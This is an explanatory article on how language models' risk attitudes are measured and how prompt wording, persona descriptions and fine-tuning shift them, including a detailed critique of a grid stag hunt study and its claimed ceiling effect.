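# How prompt wording changes risk-taking in language models, and why some models stop responding

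## Risk attitudes and how they are measured in a language model

A language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. If it is given descriptions of two investments and asked which to take, it will name one. Its answer depends on the numbers and on the rest of the prompt (all the text it receives before it answers). Adding a short sentence such as "You are risk averse" sometimes reverses the choice. Sometimes it changes nothing, perhaps because the model was already always picking the cautious option. Economists and computer scientists study both outcomes, partly because people now take financial advice from these models, and partly because some researchers want to use models in place of human players in experiments. Most of their vocabulary comes from older economic research on gambling choices.

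### Expected value, utility and the certainty equivalent

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) defines the three risk attitudes by the choice between this gamble and a certain $50. A risk-averse agent takes the $50, a risk-seeking agent takes the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent.

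Risk attitudes also come in degrees. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed $40 and a coin flip for $100. A risk-neutral agent should flip the coin. A risk-averse agent should take the $40 if it is averse enough, but one that only slightly dislikes risk will still flip for the extra $10 in expected value. Specifying how averse is enough requires a formula for utility, which is how much a payoff is worth to the agent, as distinct from its size in dollars.

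The standard formula is CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1-r)/(1-r), for r other than 1.

(At r = 1, utility is the natural logarithm of the payoff.) The number r sets the agent's risk attitude. At r = 0, utility equals the payoff and the agent is risk-neutral. A positive r makes each further dollar worth less than the one before, which produces risk aversion, and a negative r makes each further dollar worth more, which produces risk-seeking.

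When r = 0.5, the formula becomes u(x) = 2√x. Winning $100 has a utility of 20 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, so the gamble's expected utility is 10. A sure $25 also has a utility of 10, because 2√25 = 10. This $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. An agent with r = 0.5 would therefore give up half of the gamble's $50 expected value to avoid the risk.

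*Why wait?* (2026) calculates a gamble's certainty equivalent by raising each payoff to the power 1-r, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/(1-r). For the $100 gamble, this gives 100 × 0.5^(1/(1-r)). An agent with r = -1 values the gamble at about $71, and an agent prefers the guaranteed $40 once r exceeds roughly 0.24. As r approaches 1, the certainty equivalent falls towards zero. From r = 1 upwards, the formula assigns a payoff of zero a utility of minus infinity, so no prize can make up for even a small chance of getting nothing. This is more a quirk of the formula than a plausible attitude, but it matters in any task where one of the payoffs is zero.

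The "constant" in constant relative risk aversion means that multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the choices. People do not behave quite like that. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) multiplied the payoffs in a set of gambles by 20, 50 and 90. Their subjects became sharply more risk-averse when the money was real, but hardly at all when it was hypothetical, as it nearly always is for language models.

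Reading r as an attitude to risk raises another difficulty. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that a person may take a small sure sum because she likes certainty or because she has no use for a fortune. Economic models often combine these two distinct motives into a single number, and we don't know what use a language model has for money.

### Four ways to elicit an attitude

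The simplest measure is a single choice between two gambles. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gives language models many such pairs, with randomly generated numbers. In one example, option A is an even chance of $100 or $200, and option B is a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The expected values are $150 and $128. Choosing B therefore indicates strong risk aversion, since an agent with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility needs a risk-aversion coefficient r of nearly 3 to prefer it. A choice of A is much less informative, because risk-seeking, risk-neutral and moderately risk-averse agents would all make it.

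Measuring a model's risk attitude therefore requires many pairs and a utility curve fitted to all the answers. Wang and colleagues warn that such a curve means little if it predicts the choices badly. Their best-fitting curves predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A published value of r would be close to meaningless for a model whose choices are predicted that poorly.

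Offering a series of rising sure amounts yields more information from each gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented game currency) and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. They put each of the eleven questions to the model 50 times. The share of "sure" answers should rise from near zero at 5 tokens to near one at 15, and the certainty equivalent is the amount at which a smooth curve fitted to those shares crosses 50%. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. A model that gambles against 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has switched somewhere in between, and the fit places the crossing halfway.

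The best-known similar ladder is Holt and Laury's. Each of its ten questions offers a choice between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The payoffs stay the same, but the probability of getting the higher one rises from 10% to 100% over the ten questions. A risk-neutral person picks the safer option four times and then switches. Six safe choices imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68. At these payoffs, about two thirds of subjects made more than four safe choices, so some risk aversion is normal in people.

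Researchers can also measure a model's risk attitude by asking how much it would pay to take a gamble, instead of having it choose between options. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) reports what 28 language models would pay to enter the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game's expected value is infinite, but most models bid low, finite sums, as people do. The study concludes that this resemblance can arise without anything like human reasoning about risk. The game is also poor at measuring degrees of risk aversion, because every finite bid is below the infinite expected value.

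People tend to ask a high price for a gamble they own and offer a low one for a gamble they don't, so the same person looks risk-seeking as a seller and risk-averse as a buyer. For that reason, Holt and Laury asked people to choose between paired options instead of naming prices.

Questionnaires are the last of the common measures. Wang and colleagues used a 13-item scale from personal finance in which each answer has a hidden score and a higher total indicates a greater appetite for risk. One item offers a choice of game-show prizes: $1,000 in cash (score 1), a 50% chance of $5,000 (2), a 25% chance of $10,000 (3), or a 5% chance of $100,000 (4). The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000. A risk-neutral agent would choose the last option because it has the highest expected value, and would therefore get the highest score for risk-taking. The scale is useful for showing whether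 a model's appetite for risk has risen or fallen, but much less useful for measuring how large that appetite is.

### The stag hunt

All of these tasks state the odds in the prompt, but the stag hunt, a two-player game, does not. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 5. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) adapts the game to a small grid for language models.

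The stag is the risky choice, even though both hunters do best by hunting it together, because it pays 5 or nothing depending on a decision by the partner that the hunter can neither see nor control. The hare pays 1 for certain. If the hunter believes the partner will join with probability p, the expected value of the stag is 5p, so a risk-neutral hunter chooses it when p is above 20%. This threshold rises to about 45% with r = 0.5 and falls to 4% with r = -1.

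A hunter may therefore choose the hare out of risk aversion or out of doubt that the partner will join. If the partner is equally likely to pick either animal, the stag is worth 2.5 on average, and under CRRA utility only an agent with an r above about 0.57 would choose the hare. An agent that thinks the partner has a 10% chance of joining would choose the hare even if it is risk-neutral. So when a sentence in the prompt moves a model from stag to hare, it may have changed how the model treats risk, its estimate of p, or both, and the choice alone does not show which.

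### Choice probability and temperature

The agent described so far always picks the option with the higher utility, whereas a language model picks each option with some probability. At each step, the model computes a score for every word or word-piece it could produce next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt requires a one-letter answer, the probabilities of "A" and "B" at that step are the model's choice probabilities, and the program draws one answer at random according to these probabilities.

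Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If "A" scores one point more than "B" and there are no other possible answers, "A" comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "A" approaches 100%. By convention, a setting of zero means that the model always gives its most probable answer, however small that answer's lead.

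Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a rule that economists have long used for human choices. For a risky and a safe option, the logistic choice rule reads:

P(risky) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(U_risky - U_safe))).

Here U is the expected utility of each option, and b sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. For the agent with r = 0.5, the $100 gamble has a utility of 10 and a sure $16 has a utility of 8. Given that choice, the agent gambles 55% of the time with b = 0.1, 88% of the time with b = 1, and practically always with b = 10. If the sure amount is $25, the two utilities are equal and the probability of gambling is 50% for any b. This is why the ladder locates the certainty equivalent at the 50% crossing. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising b.

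Buchanan and Foster obtained the choice probabilities in two ways. For models whose internals are public, they read the scores directly, which takes only one pass through the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep the scores hidden, so for their models the two economists asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers. This works only at a temperature above zero, because at zero the answers are all identical or nearly so.

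Combining the logistic rule with CRRA utility, however, makes very risk-averse agents look less risk-averse than they are. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. Agents with an r below 0.19 prefer the gamble. As r rises, the predicted chance of gambling falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then climbs, although it should keep falling. This happens because the utilities of both options approach zero at high values of r, so the difference between them shrinks, and the rule treats a small difference as near-indifference. The same choice frequency can then fit two quite different values of r. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend placing the randomness in r itself, which removes the problem.

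### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure is already at the top of its range, so further increases in what is being measured don't show. For example, if a test of twenty sums is so easy that every competent student gets all of them right, the best student and a merely competent one both score 20. Extra lessons might improve both students, but they can't raise either score. The same problem at the bottom of the range is usually called a floor effect, as when a test is so hard that everyone scores zero.

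Measures of risk attitude also cover a limited range. On the ladder from 5 to 15 tokens, an agent with r = 0.5 values the gamble at exactly 5 tokens, the lowest rung. Any agent more averse than that takes the sure amount on all eleven rungs, so an instruction that raised r from 0.6 to 0.9 would not change the results. Holt and Laury's menu likewise has a single class, labelled "stay in bed", for everyone with an r above 1.37.

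A single question at a temperature of zero has the narrowest range, since it records only which answer was most probable. Suppose a model assigns the hare a probability of 99%, and a new sentence in the prompt cuts this to 55%. The model answers "hare" both times. Someone who looks only at the answers will conclude that the model ignored the sentence, but the choice probabilities show that it nearly changed the answer.

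## The grid stag hunt experiment that added one sentence to the prompt

A program that has to cooperate with human teammates must first practise with people or learn from records of their behaviour, and both are slow and expensive to obtain. In a paper presented in 2025 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence, Justus and Baber of the University of Birmingham tested whether a language model could generate such records instead. Human players differ in how much risk they take, so simulated players that all played alike would make poor practice partners. The researchers tried to create these differences by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

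The experiment used three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral. The numbers in the Llama names are billions of parameters (the values a model learns in training), so the larger Llama is almost nine times the size of the smaller. All three are much less capable than the models people use now, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### The grid and the prompt

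The two hunters, Blue and Purple, share a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two hares. Justus and Baber used 15 layouts of this grid. The model plays Blue, and the prompt describes each layout only by four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to that hunter's nearest hare. The prompt also names the game as a stag hunt and gives the rewards, 5 points for a shared stag and 1 for a hare. The model must answer in exactly one word, "Stag" or "Hare". Justus and Baber set the temperature to zero.

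An example prompt from a later part of the study shows the information the model has. Blue's nearest hare is two cells right and two down, and the stag is four cells right and one down. Purple's nearest hare is one cell left and two down, and the stag is in the next cell. Hunters can't move diagonally, so Blue is four moves from a hare and five from the stag, while Purple is three moves from a hare and one from the stag. Someone in Blue's place would probably guess that Purple will go for the stag, and would join in. The prompt sets no penalty for moving, so the distances help only as clues to what Purple will do.

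Justus and Baber added the line "You are risk averse." or its opposite to this prompt, left the rest of the text unchanged, and compared the answers with those to the prompt without the added line. At a temperature of zero, any change in the answer almost certainly comes from that line.

The payoffs are less clear, because the prompt gives the rewards for a shared stag and for a hare but not for hunting the stag alone. The risk of choosing the stag depends entirely on that missing number. Anyone who knows the game will fill in zero, and the models probably did too, since the prompt names the game and descriptions of it are common in training text. But a model could also assume that a hunter whose partner fails to turn up can still catch a hare. In that case the stag carries no risk, and "You are risk averse" gives no reason to avoid it. Or a model could assume that a failed hunt loses points,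 which would make the hare attractive even without an instruction. Two models may therefore give different answers only because they assumed different payoffs.

The payoff table printed in the paper doesn't settle the matter because it appears to contain a mistake. It gives 1 point to a hunter who goes for the stag alone and 0 to the partner who takes a hare. With those payoffs, taking a hare is never the better choice. If Purple hunts the stag, Blue gets 5 for joining in and 0 for taking a hare. If Purple takes a hare, Blue gets 1 for hunting the stag and at most 1 for taking a hare. Hunting the stag guarantees at least 1 point, while taking a hare may earn nothing, so a cautious player should hunt the stag. Justus and Baber's measure treats "hare" as the risk-averse answer, so under these payoffs it would be reversed.

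The printed table most likely swaps the two numbers, since switching them back restores the ordinary stag hunt. The example prompts state the rewards in words and contain no table, so the error may not have affected any model's answer. But anyone who tries to repeat the experiment from the paper will have to decide which game to run.

### Agreement with expert judges

Before changing the models' attitude to risk, Justus and Baber checked whether the models' ordinary choices made sense by comparing them with the choices of 30 human participants and the verdicts of two expert judges. The participants' choices came from *How Can Artificial Intelligence Teammates Know What Humans Want?*, a 2024 study by Baber and colleagues that used eye-tracking to infer players' goals.

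The comparison uses kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Kappa is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. If two raters agree on 80% of layouts and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.60. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0.

The two large models scored 0.60 and 0.58 for agreement with the expert judges, while the 30 participants scored 0.07, hardly better than chance. Justus and Baber take the models' scores as a sign that the models applied the same criteria consistently from one layout to the next. This may well be right, but the result is awkward for a study of models as stand-ins for people, since the models resembled the two judges much more than they resembled the 30 players. The players' choices were not necessarily wrong, because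 the best move in a stag hunt depends on what the partner will do. A participant who expected little cooperation from Purple could sensibly take a hare where the judges preferred the stag.

The paper's conclusion also reports an F1 score of over 80% for Llama 3.1 70B against the judges. F1 combines the share of the model's "Hare" answers that the judges agreed with and the share of the judges' "Hare" answers that the model matched. Kappa is the better measure here because it corrects for agreement by chance, which F1 does not. If the judges picked the hare in two-thirds of the layouts, a program that always printed "Hare" would have an F1 of 0.80 for that answer and a kappa of zero.

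Llama 3.1 8B did much worse. It nearly always answered "Stag", and its recall for the hare was 0.10, meaning it answered "Hare" in only a tenth of the cases where the experts did.

These statistics are hard to reconcile with 15 layouts. A recall of 0.10 on so few layouts is possible only if the judges chose the hare in exactly ten of them and the model chose it in one of those ten. But with ten hare layouts and five stag layouts, no pattern of answers gives a kappa of 0.60 or 0.58. The nearest possible values are 0.61 and 0.57. So the figures must come from more decisions or from some kind of averaging, perhaps over the two judges. A set of 30 decisions in which the judges chose the hare 21 times would reproduce all three figures after rounding, though other totals might too. The discrepancy is small and doesn't overturn the comparison between models and participants, but it leaves unclear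 how many separate decisions each score is based on.

### The shift in the risk index

To measure the effect of the inserted line, Justus and Baber defined a risk index:

risk index = (hare choices - stag choices) / all choices.

The index runs from -1, when the model always answers "Stag", to 1, when it always answers "Hare". A model counted as risk-seeking if its index was between -1 and -0.2, neutral between -0.2 and 0.2, and risk-averse between 0.2 and 1. The formula uses 15 decisions, one for each layout.

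With 15 answers, the index is coarse. Changing one answer from "Stag" to "Hare" adds one hare and removes one stag, which raises the index by 2/15, or about 0.13. No model can score exactly zero, because 15 is odd. Seven hares give -0.07 and eight give 0.07, and both count as neutral. Nine hares give exactly 0.2, which is both the upper limit of the neutral range and the lower limit of the risk-averse range. A model with eight hares is therefore one answer from the border and two from being clearly "risk-averse".

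Without an instruction, Llama 3.1 70B scored towards the neutral or stag-hunting part of the scale, and Mixtral was more cautious. Justus and Baber report that an added sentence could make either model act risk-averse or risk-seeking. A risk-averse model chooses hare in at least nine of 15 answers and a risk-seeking model in at most six, so moving from the first range to the second takes at least three changed answers.

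Rerunning the same 15 prompts wouldn't show whether a shift would appear on other layouts, because at a temperature of zero the answers would be the same. That question needs a statistical test. Suppose the instruction changes five answers, all from "Stag" to "Hare". If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. For six changes, the figure is about 3%. By the customary 5% standard, then, at least six answers have to change, all in the same direction, before the shift is convincing. Six such changes move the index by 0.8, which is 40% of its range. A smaller shift could be real, but 15 layouts are too few to show it.

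The labels cause a further problem because the index counts hares without regard to whether the hare was a sensible choice. Suppose the expert judges did choose the hare in ten layouts out of 15. A model that agreed with them every time would score (10 - 5)/15 = 0.33 and count as risk-averse. With a different selection of layouts, the same model might have come out as neutral or risk-seeking. So the starting indices show that Mixtral was more cautious than Llama on these layouts, but they don't show how either compares with a risk-neutral player. The change in a model's index when the line is added is more informative than the index itself, because the layouts are the same before and after.

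Even a large change doesn't show whether the added sentence altered how the model treats risk or what it expects Purple to do. Accounts of the stag hunt also routinely describe the hare as the safe choice and the stag as the risky one. A model that has learned this association can respond to "risk averse" with "Hare" without comparing the payoffs or reading the distances.

Checking which layouts change would be one way to tell these apart. A model that weighs the risk should switch to the hare first where Purple is far from the stag and last where Purple is next to it, whereas a model that merely matches words would switch everywhere at once. A total below 15 hares can't separate the two cases, and a total of 15 could come from either a word-matcher or an extremely cautious player.

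Justus and Baber draw a fairly modest conclusion from this part of the study, that instructed models can produce different risk profiles for team exercises "rather than serving as generic human analogues". They warn that the behaviour may not carry over to richer environments or larger groups without new prompts. In their abstract they go further and describe the models' outputs as mirroring the variability of human participants. The evidence for this stronger claim is thin, because people vary for many reasons, and a similar spread of scores doesn't mean that any one instructed model plays like any one person.

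### Movement across the grid

In the last experiment, the models had to move across a grid one step at a time. The Blue hunter started in the top left corner and the Purple hunter in the top right. The prompt asked for a direction (left, right, up, down or stay) instead of an animal. After every move, the program described the new positions and asked again, until both hunters had reached a target. Justus and Baber ran Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral in neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking versions. For comparison, ten people played nine rounds each with a keyboard.

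The models' paths looked much like the human ones. In several rounds both the people and Llama went for the stag, and in one of those rounds the human player walked around a hare to reach it. Mixtral took slightly different routes. The comparison was made by eye against a chosen participant's paths, so it shows little more than that the models can walk sensibly to a target. Single moves also reveal little about attitude to risk. In the example described earlier, the hare and the stag both lie to the right and below, so the sample answer from a model told to be risk-seeking, "RIGHT", is a good first step towards either animal.

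The human players' preference for the stag doesn't show that they were risk-seeking, although Justus and Baber interpret it that way. Purple's script split its targets between hare and stag 70 to 30, but the discussion of the results describes Purple as preferring the stag. Going for the stag would have been worth 1.5 points on average if Purple chose it 30% of the time, and 3.5 if Purple chose it 70% of the time. A hare was worth 1, so a risk-neutral player who knew the odds would have chosen the stag in either case. The participants didn't know the odds, but Purple always moved straight after they did, which gave them the impression that it was responding to them. Someone who believes that their partner will follow has good reason to lead it to the stag.

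### Whether the larger models reached a ceiling

Justus and Baber write in their conclusion that "larger models exhibited a ceiling effect in the constrained 5 × 5 grid", the claim that has attracted attention to the study. They suggest that a different grid size, different object descriptions or different prompt phrasing could reduce the effect. They did not test any of these changes, and they list environment design and prompt detail as subjects for further study.

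It is unclear what the ceiling was. The discussion of the risk index covers only Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral, and by that account both moved in either direction when the added line told them to, so neither was stuck. Perhaps the instruction moved a model all the way to one end of the scale, so that it answered "Hare" in all 15 layouts. The index would then be 1, and a stronger sentence, such as "You are extremely risk averse", could not raise it. The small grid could contribute to such a ceiling, since no two cells are more than eight moves apart and many layouts must look alike. But the instruction would then have worked as well as the index could show, so it would be wrong to cite the result as evidence that large models ignore instructions about risk.

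The study gives even less support to the word "larger". Showing an effect of size requires a comparison with a smaller model, but the discussion of the instructions doesn't include Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing the two large models doesn't isolate size either, because they come from different companies and were trained differently. Even which one is larger is debatable, since Mixtral has about 141 billion parameters but uses only about 39 billion for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 70B uses all of its 70 billion. The natural test would compare the two Llama models, which belong to the same family, on the same layouts and with the same three versions of the prompt.

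The model that the paper reports as giving nearly the same answer regardless of the layout is the small one, Llama 3.1 8B. If it answered "Stag" in 14 layouts out of 15, its index would be -0.87. Telling it to be risk-seeking could then change at most one answer, so the index would be almost useless for measuring that instruction's effect (a floor effect). Telling it to be risk-averse could still raise the index through nearly its whole range. If that instruction failed too, the limits of the scale could not explain the failure, and one would have to look for the cause in the model, the wording or the missing payoff.

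This difference between the two directions also matters for newer models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports high rates of stag hunting in the plain version of the game, among a group that includes Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It attributes this to the fact that hunting the stag together is already a stable outcome, in which neither hunter can gain by switching alone. On the index used by Justus and Baber, such models would start close to -1, so an instruction to seek risk would change little. However, when the prompt included a score for how similar the other player was to the model, a low score made the models less willing to risk hunting the stag, even though the prompt didn't mention their own attitude to risk.

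A model's developer may also matter more than its size. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Size still mattered, since within a single generation of OpenAI's models the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the small GPT-5 Mini and Nano. But a pattern across two or three models from different companies could easily come from differences in how the companies trained them.

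The models in Affonso's comparison, by contrast, were nearly all alike in their attitude to risk, with 20 of the 25 scoring below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. This suggests that a willingness to take risks is not why recent models hunt the stag so readily. The two studies can be compared only loosely, because they used different measures and different selections of models. Still, a model that avoids gambles but hunts stags probably hunts them because it predicts that its partner will too, and in that case a high rate of stag hunting is a poor measure of its attitude to risk.

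## Instructions that name a risk attitude: labels, tones and personality descriptions

A risk instruction changes only the model's input. The program puts the instruction before the question, often in the system prompt (text that a developer writes and the model receives before the user's words). The model computes the probabilities of its possible answers from the combined text. The books and web pages used to train it describe many cautious people turning down gambles, so the words "risk averse" should make the model more likely to turn down a gamble.

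How much an instruction changes a model's response depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may treat an instruction as more text to continue. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests paired with suitable replies, which makes it more likely to follow the instruction.

### One questionnaire in three tones

Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of model their 13-item personal finance questionnaire, with instructions in three tones. The direct instructions tell the model to answer with a letter and don't mention risk. The cautious ones tell it to answer as, for example, "a cautious, risk-averse investor planning for retirement". The aggressive ones tell it to answer as someone like a young trader who is "comfortable with high risk for high rewards". Each tone has five phrasings, and the researchers ran each phrasing 20 times at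 a temperature of 0.7, so every average comes from 100 completed questionnaires.

Each of the 13 items scores at least 1, so the lowest possible total is 13. The highest is 47 (8 × 4 + 5 × 3) in the usual scoring key, where eight items go up to 4 and five stop at 3 because they offer only two or three answers.

| Model | Direct | Aggressive | Cautious | Aggressive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
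| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |

Changing the prompt's tone moves the two tuned models across more than 80% of the 34-point scale, compared with 29% for base Llama and 60% for base Qwen. Tuned Qwen is 2.4 points from the top under an aggressive prompt, and tuned Llama is 1.7 points from the bottom under a cautious one, so a stronger instruction in the same direction could move either score only slightly further.

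The base models' scores may have moved less because the models ignored the instruction or because they answered erratically. A program that picked answers at random would average about 30, the middle of the scale. A model that followed the aggressive instruction perfectly on half the items and guessed on the rest would score about 38.5, close to base Qwen's 38.2. Wang and colleagues found that totals varied less from run to run in the tuned models, which suggests that guessing explains at least part of the gap between base and tuned models.

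They also tested a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Tone shifted their results by only 8.4 and 9.9 points, respectively. But a reasoning model normally writes out its thinking before it answers, and the experiment capped every reply at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The low figure for the DeepSeek model is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning models respond when they have enough tokens to write out their thinking.

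The scores also don't isolate the effect of the label. Only one of the five cautious phrasings contains the term "risk-averse". The others describe people with a reason to be careful, such as a retiree on a fixed income or a parent saving for a child's college fund. The averages pool all five, so they measure the effect of a cautious tone that combines labels and circumstances.

### Teaching a degree of risk aversion

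A tone indicates whether to seek or avoid risk, but not how strongly. "Cautious" could mean an r of 0.3 or an r of 3. Wang and colleagues tried to convey the degree through examples. They chose a target utility function and used it to determine the preferred gamble in randomly generated pairs. They then put up to 40 of these solved pairs into the prompt, with an instruction to follow the risk attitude in the examples, and counted how often the model's choices on new pairs matched those implied by the function.

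Adding examples did not improve the match in any of the models. Part of the difficulty is that agents with quite different attitudes often make the same choice, so one solved pair reveals very little. The model would have to infer a curve from many pairs, whereas the word "cautious" refers to a type of person described many times in its training data. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, however, and the far stronger models of 2026 may be better at this kind of inference.

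The same sort of material did work when the researchers used it to change the models' parameters. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which makes the target's answer more probable, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses both answers and raises the probability of the target's choice relative to the rejected one. For a target with r = 1, Llama matched 83.4% of new choices after supervised fine-tuning and 92.2% after DPO, while Qwen matched 86.0% and 88.6%. Even the true utility function would have matched only 94.3%, because the logistic choice rule made the target's choices partly random.

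With a strongly risk-seeking target, r = -5, DPO brought both tuned models to about 98%. That target may be easy to imitate. Its utility rises with the sixth power of the payoff, so a prize twice as large is worth 64 times as much. The chance of winning the larger prize ranged from 20% to 80%, and even a fourfold advantage in probability makes up for a top prize that is at most about 1.26 times smaller. A model that ignored the probabilities and always took the gamble with the biggest prize would therefore match this target most of the time.

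After the training, Wang and colleagues gave the models the questionnaire again in the direct tone. Qwen, trained towards an extreme appetite for gambles (r = -5), scored 28.1, up from 22.7. Before training, a single sentence in the aggressive prompt had raised the score to 44.6, an increase about four times as large. On a separate questionnaire about everyday risks, training mainly changed the answers about money, with smaller differences for health, ethics and social life. By contrast, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that risk aversion trained into models of 9 to 31 billion parameters carried over to settings outside the training data.

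### Personality descriptions

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People who are more open to experience tend to be more willing to gamble for gains. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether describing a personality to a model would produce the same pattern.

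They asked each model for the smallest sum it would accept instead of a gamble, which is its certainty equivalent. They used 56 gambles, repeated the whole set 15 times and told the model to think step by step. To the answers they fitted a curve in which a gain of x is worth x^α. The number α does the work of 1-r in CRRA utility, so an α below 1 means risk aversion and an α above 1 means risk-seeking. (The full model also allows for losses and for distorted probabilities.)

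Without a personality description, most of the models calculated expected values. GPT-4o had an α of 0.99, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash both had 1.00. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, GPT-4o's median answer was $50, while the human subjects in a 1992 experiment gave $36.

The personality descriptions are lists of adjectives at nine strengths. The lists for openness use twelve pairs of adjectives, and the first pair runs from "extremely unimaginative" at the lowest level to "extremely imaginative" at the highest. Hartley and colleagues used levels 1, 3, 7 and 9 and measured the rank correlation between the level and α. A correlation of 1 would mean that α always rose with openness, and -1 that it always fell.

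| Model | Correlation of openness with α |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | -0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | -0.51 |

The same description therefore made some models bolder and others more cautious. In GPT-4o, only openness, of the five traits, had a significant effect on gambles for gains. Extraversion came next at 0.21, even though only its list contains "adventurous and daring".

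Hartley and colleagues conclude that human-like biases tend to disappear in distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku fit that conclusion for gains. Gemini does not, because the smaller model, Flash, responded more strongly than Pro and in the opposite direction from people. The evidence for the conclusion is fairly weak, since there are only three pairs of models and one is an exception.

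Another problem is that the openness list also covers intelligence, with "unintelligent" and "unanalytical" at the low end and "intelligent" and "analytical" at the high end. In GPT-4o, α rose with openness but never went clearly above 1, so greater openness brought the model's valuations closer to the expected value without making it risk-seeking. A model playing an intelligent, analytical person might do this by getting the arithmetic right. That explanation fits Claude 3 Sonnet less well, because it was risk-averse at low openness and risk-seeking at high openness, and correct arithmetic wouldn't lead a model to value a gamble above its expected value.

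### Investor roles and fictional people

A prompt can also assign a role. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. One sentence before the questions told the model to think of itself as either a rational investor who uses expected utility or "a real-world retail investor". On the preference questions, the rational-investor role raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points, and the retail-investor role lowered it by 3.9.

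These effects are small compared with those Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. In one question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a final total of either a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so an agent that cares only about final wealth should make the same choice in both. Bini and colleagues count choosing the sure option both times as rational. Choosing the gamble both times would be just as consistent, but they classify it as "other". The role therefore instructs the model to be consistent but doesn't specify a risk preference.

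The average may also hide large changes. Without a role, the four most advanced models gave rational answers exactly 0% or 100% of the time in 18 of their 24 combinations of model and preference question. There are 72 such combinations across all twelve models, so the average could have risen by 4.3 points because about three of them went from 0% to 100% while the rest stayed the same, or because many of them rose a little.

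Longer instructions did not help. On three of the questions, a four-step procedure for computing expected utility made no improvement. A summary of common human errors, followed by an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Alternatively, several paragraphs describing how people misjudge gambles may have made those errors more likely, and the one sentence forbidding them may have been too weak to cancel the effect.

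Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tried much fuller descriptions. They had models play a money-sharing game as 60 fictional people from a public dataset, each with an age, an occupation, a home town and a short character sketch. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of a pot and keeps the whole pot if the other refuses. The proposer risks no money, so the game doesn't measure risk attitude, but it does show how much a persona can change a choice.

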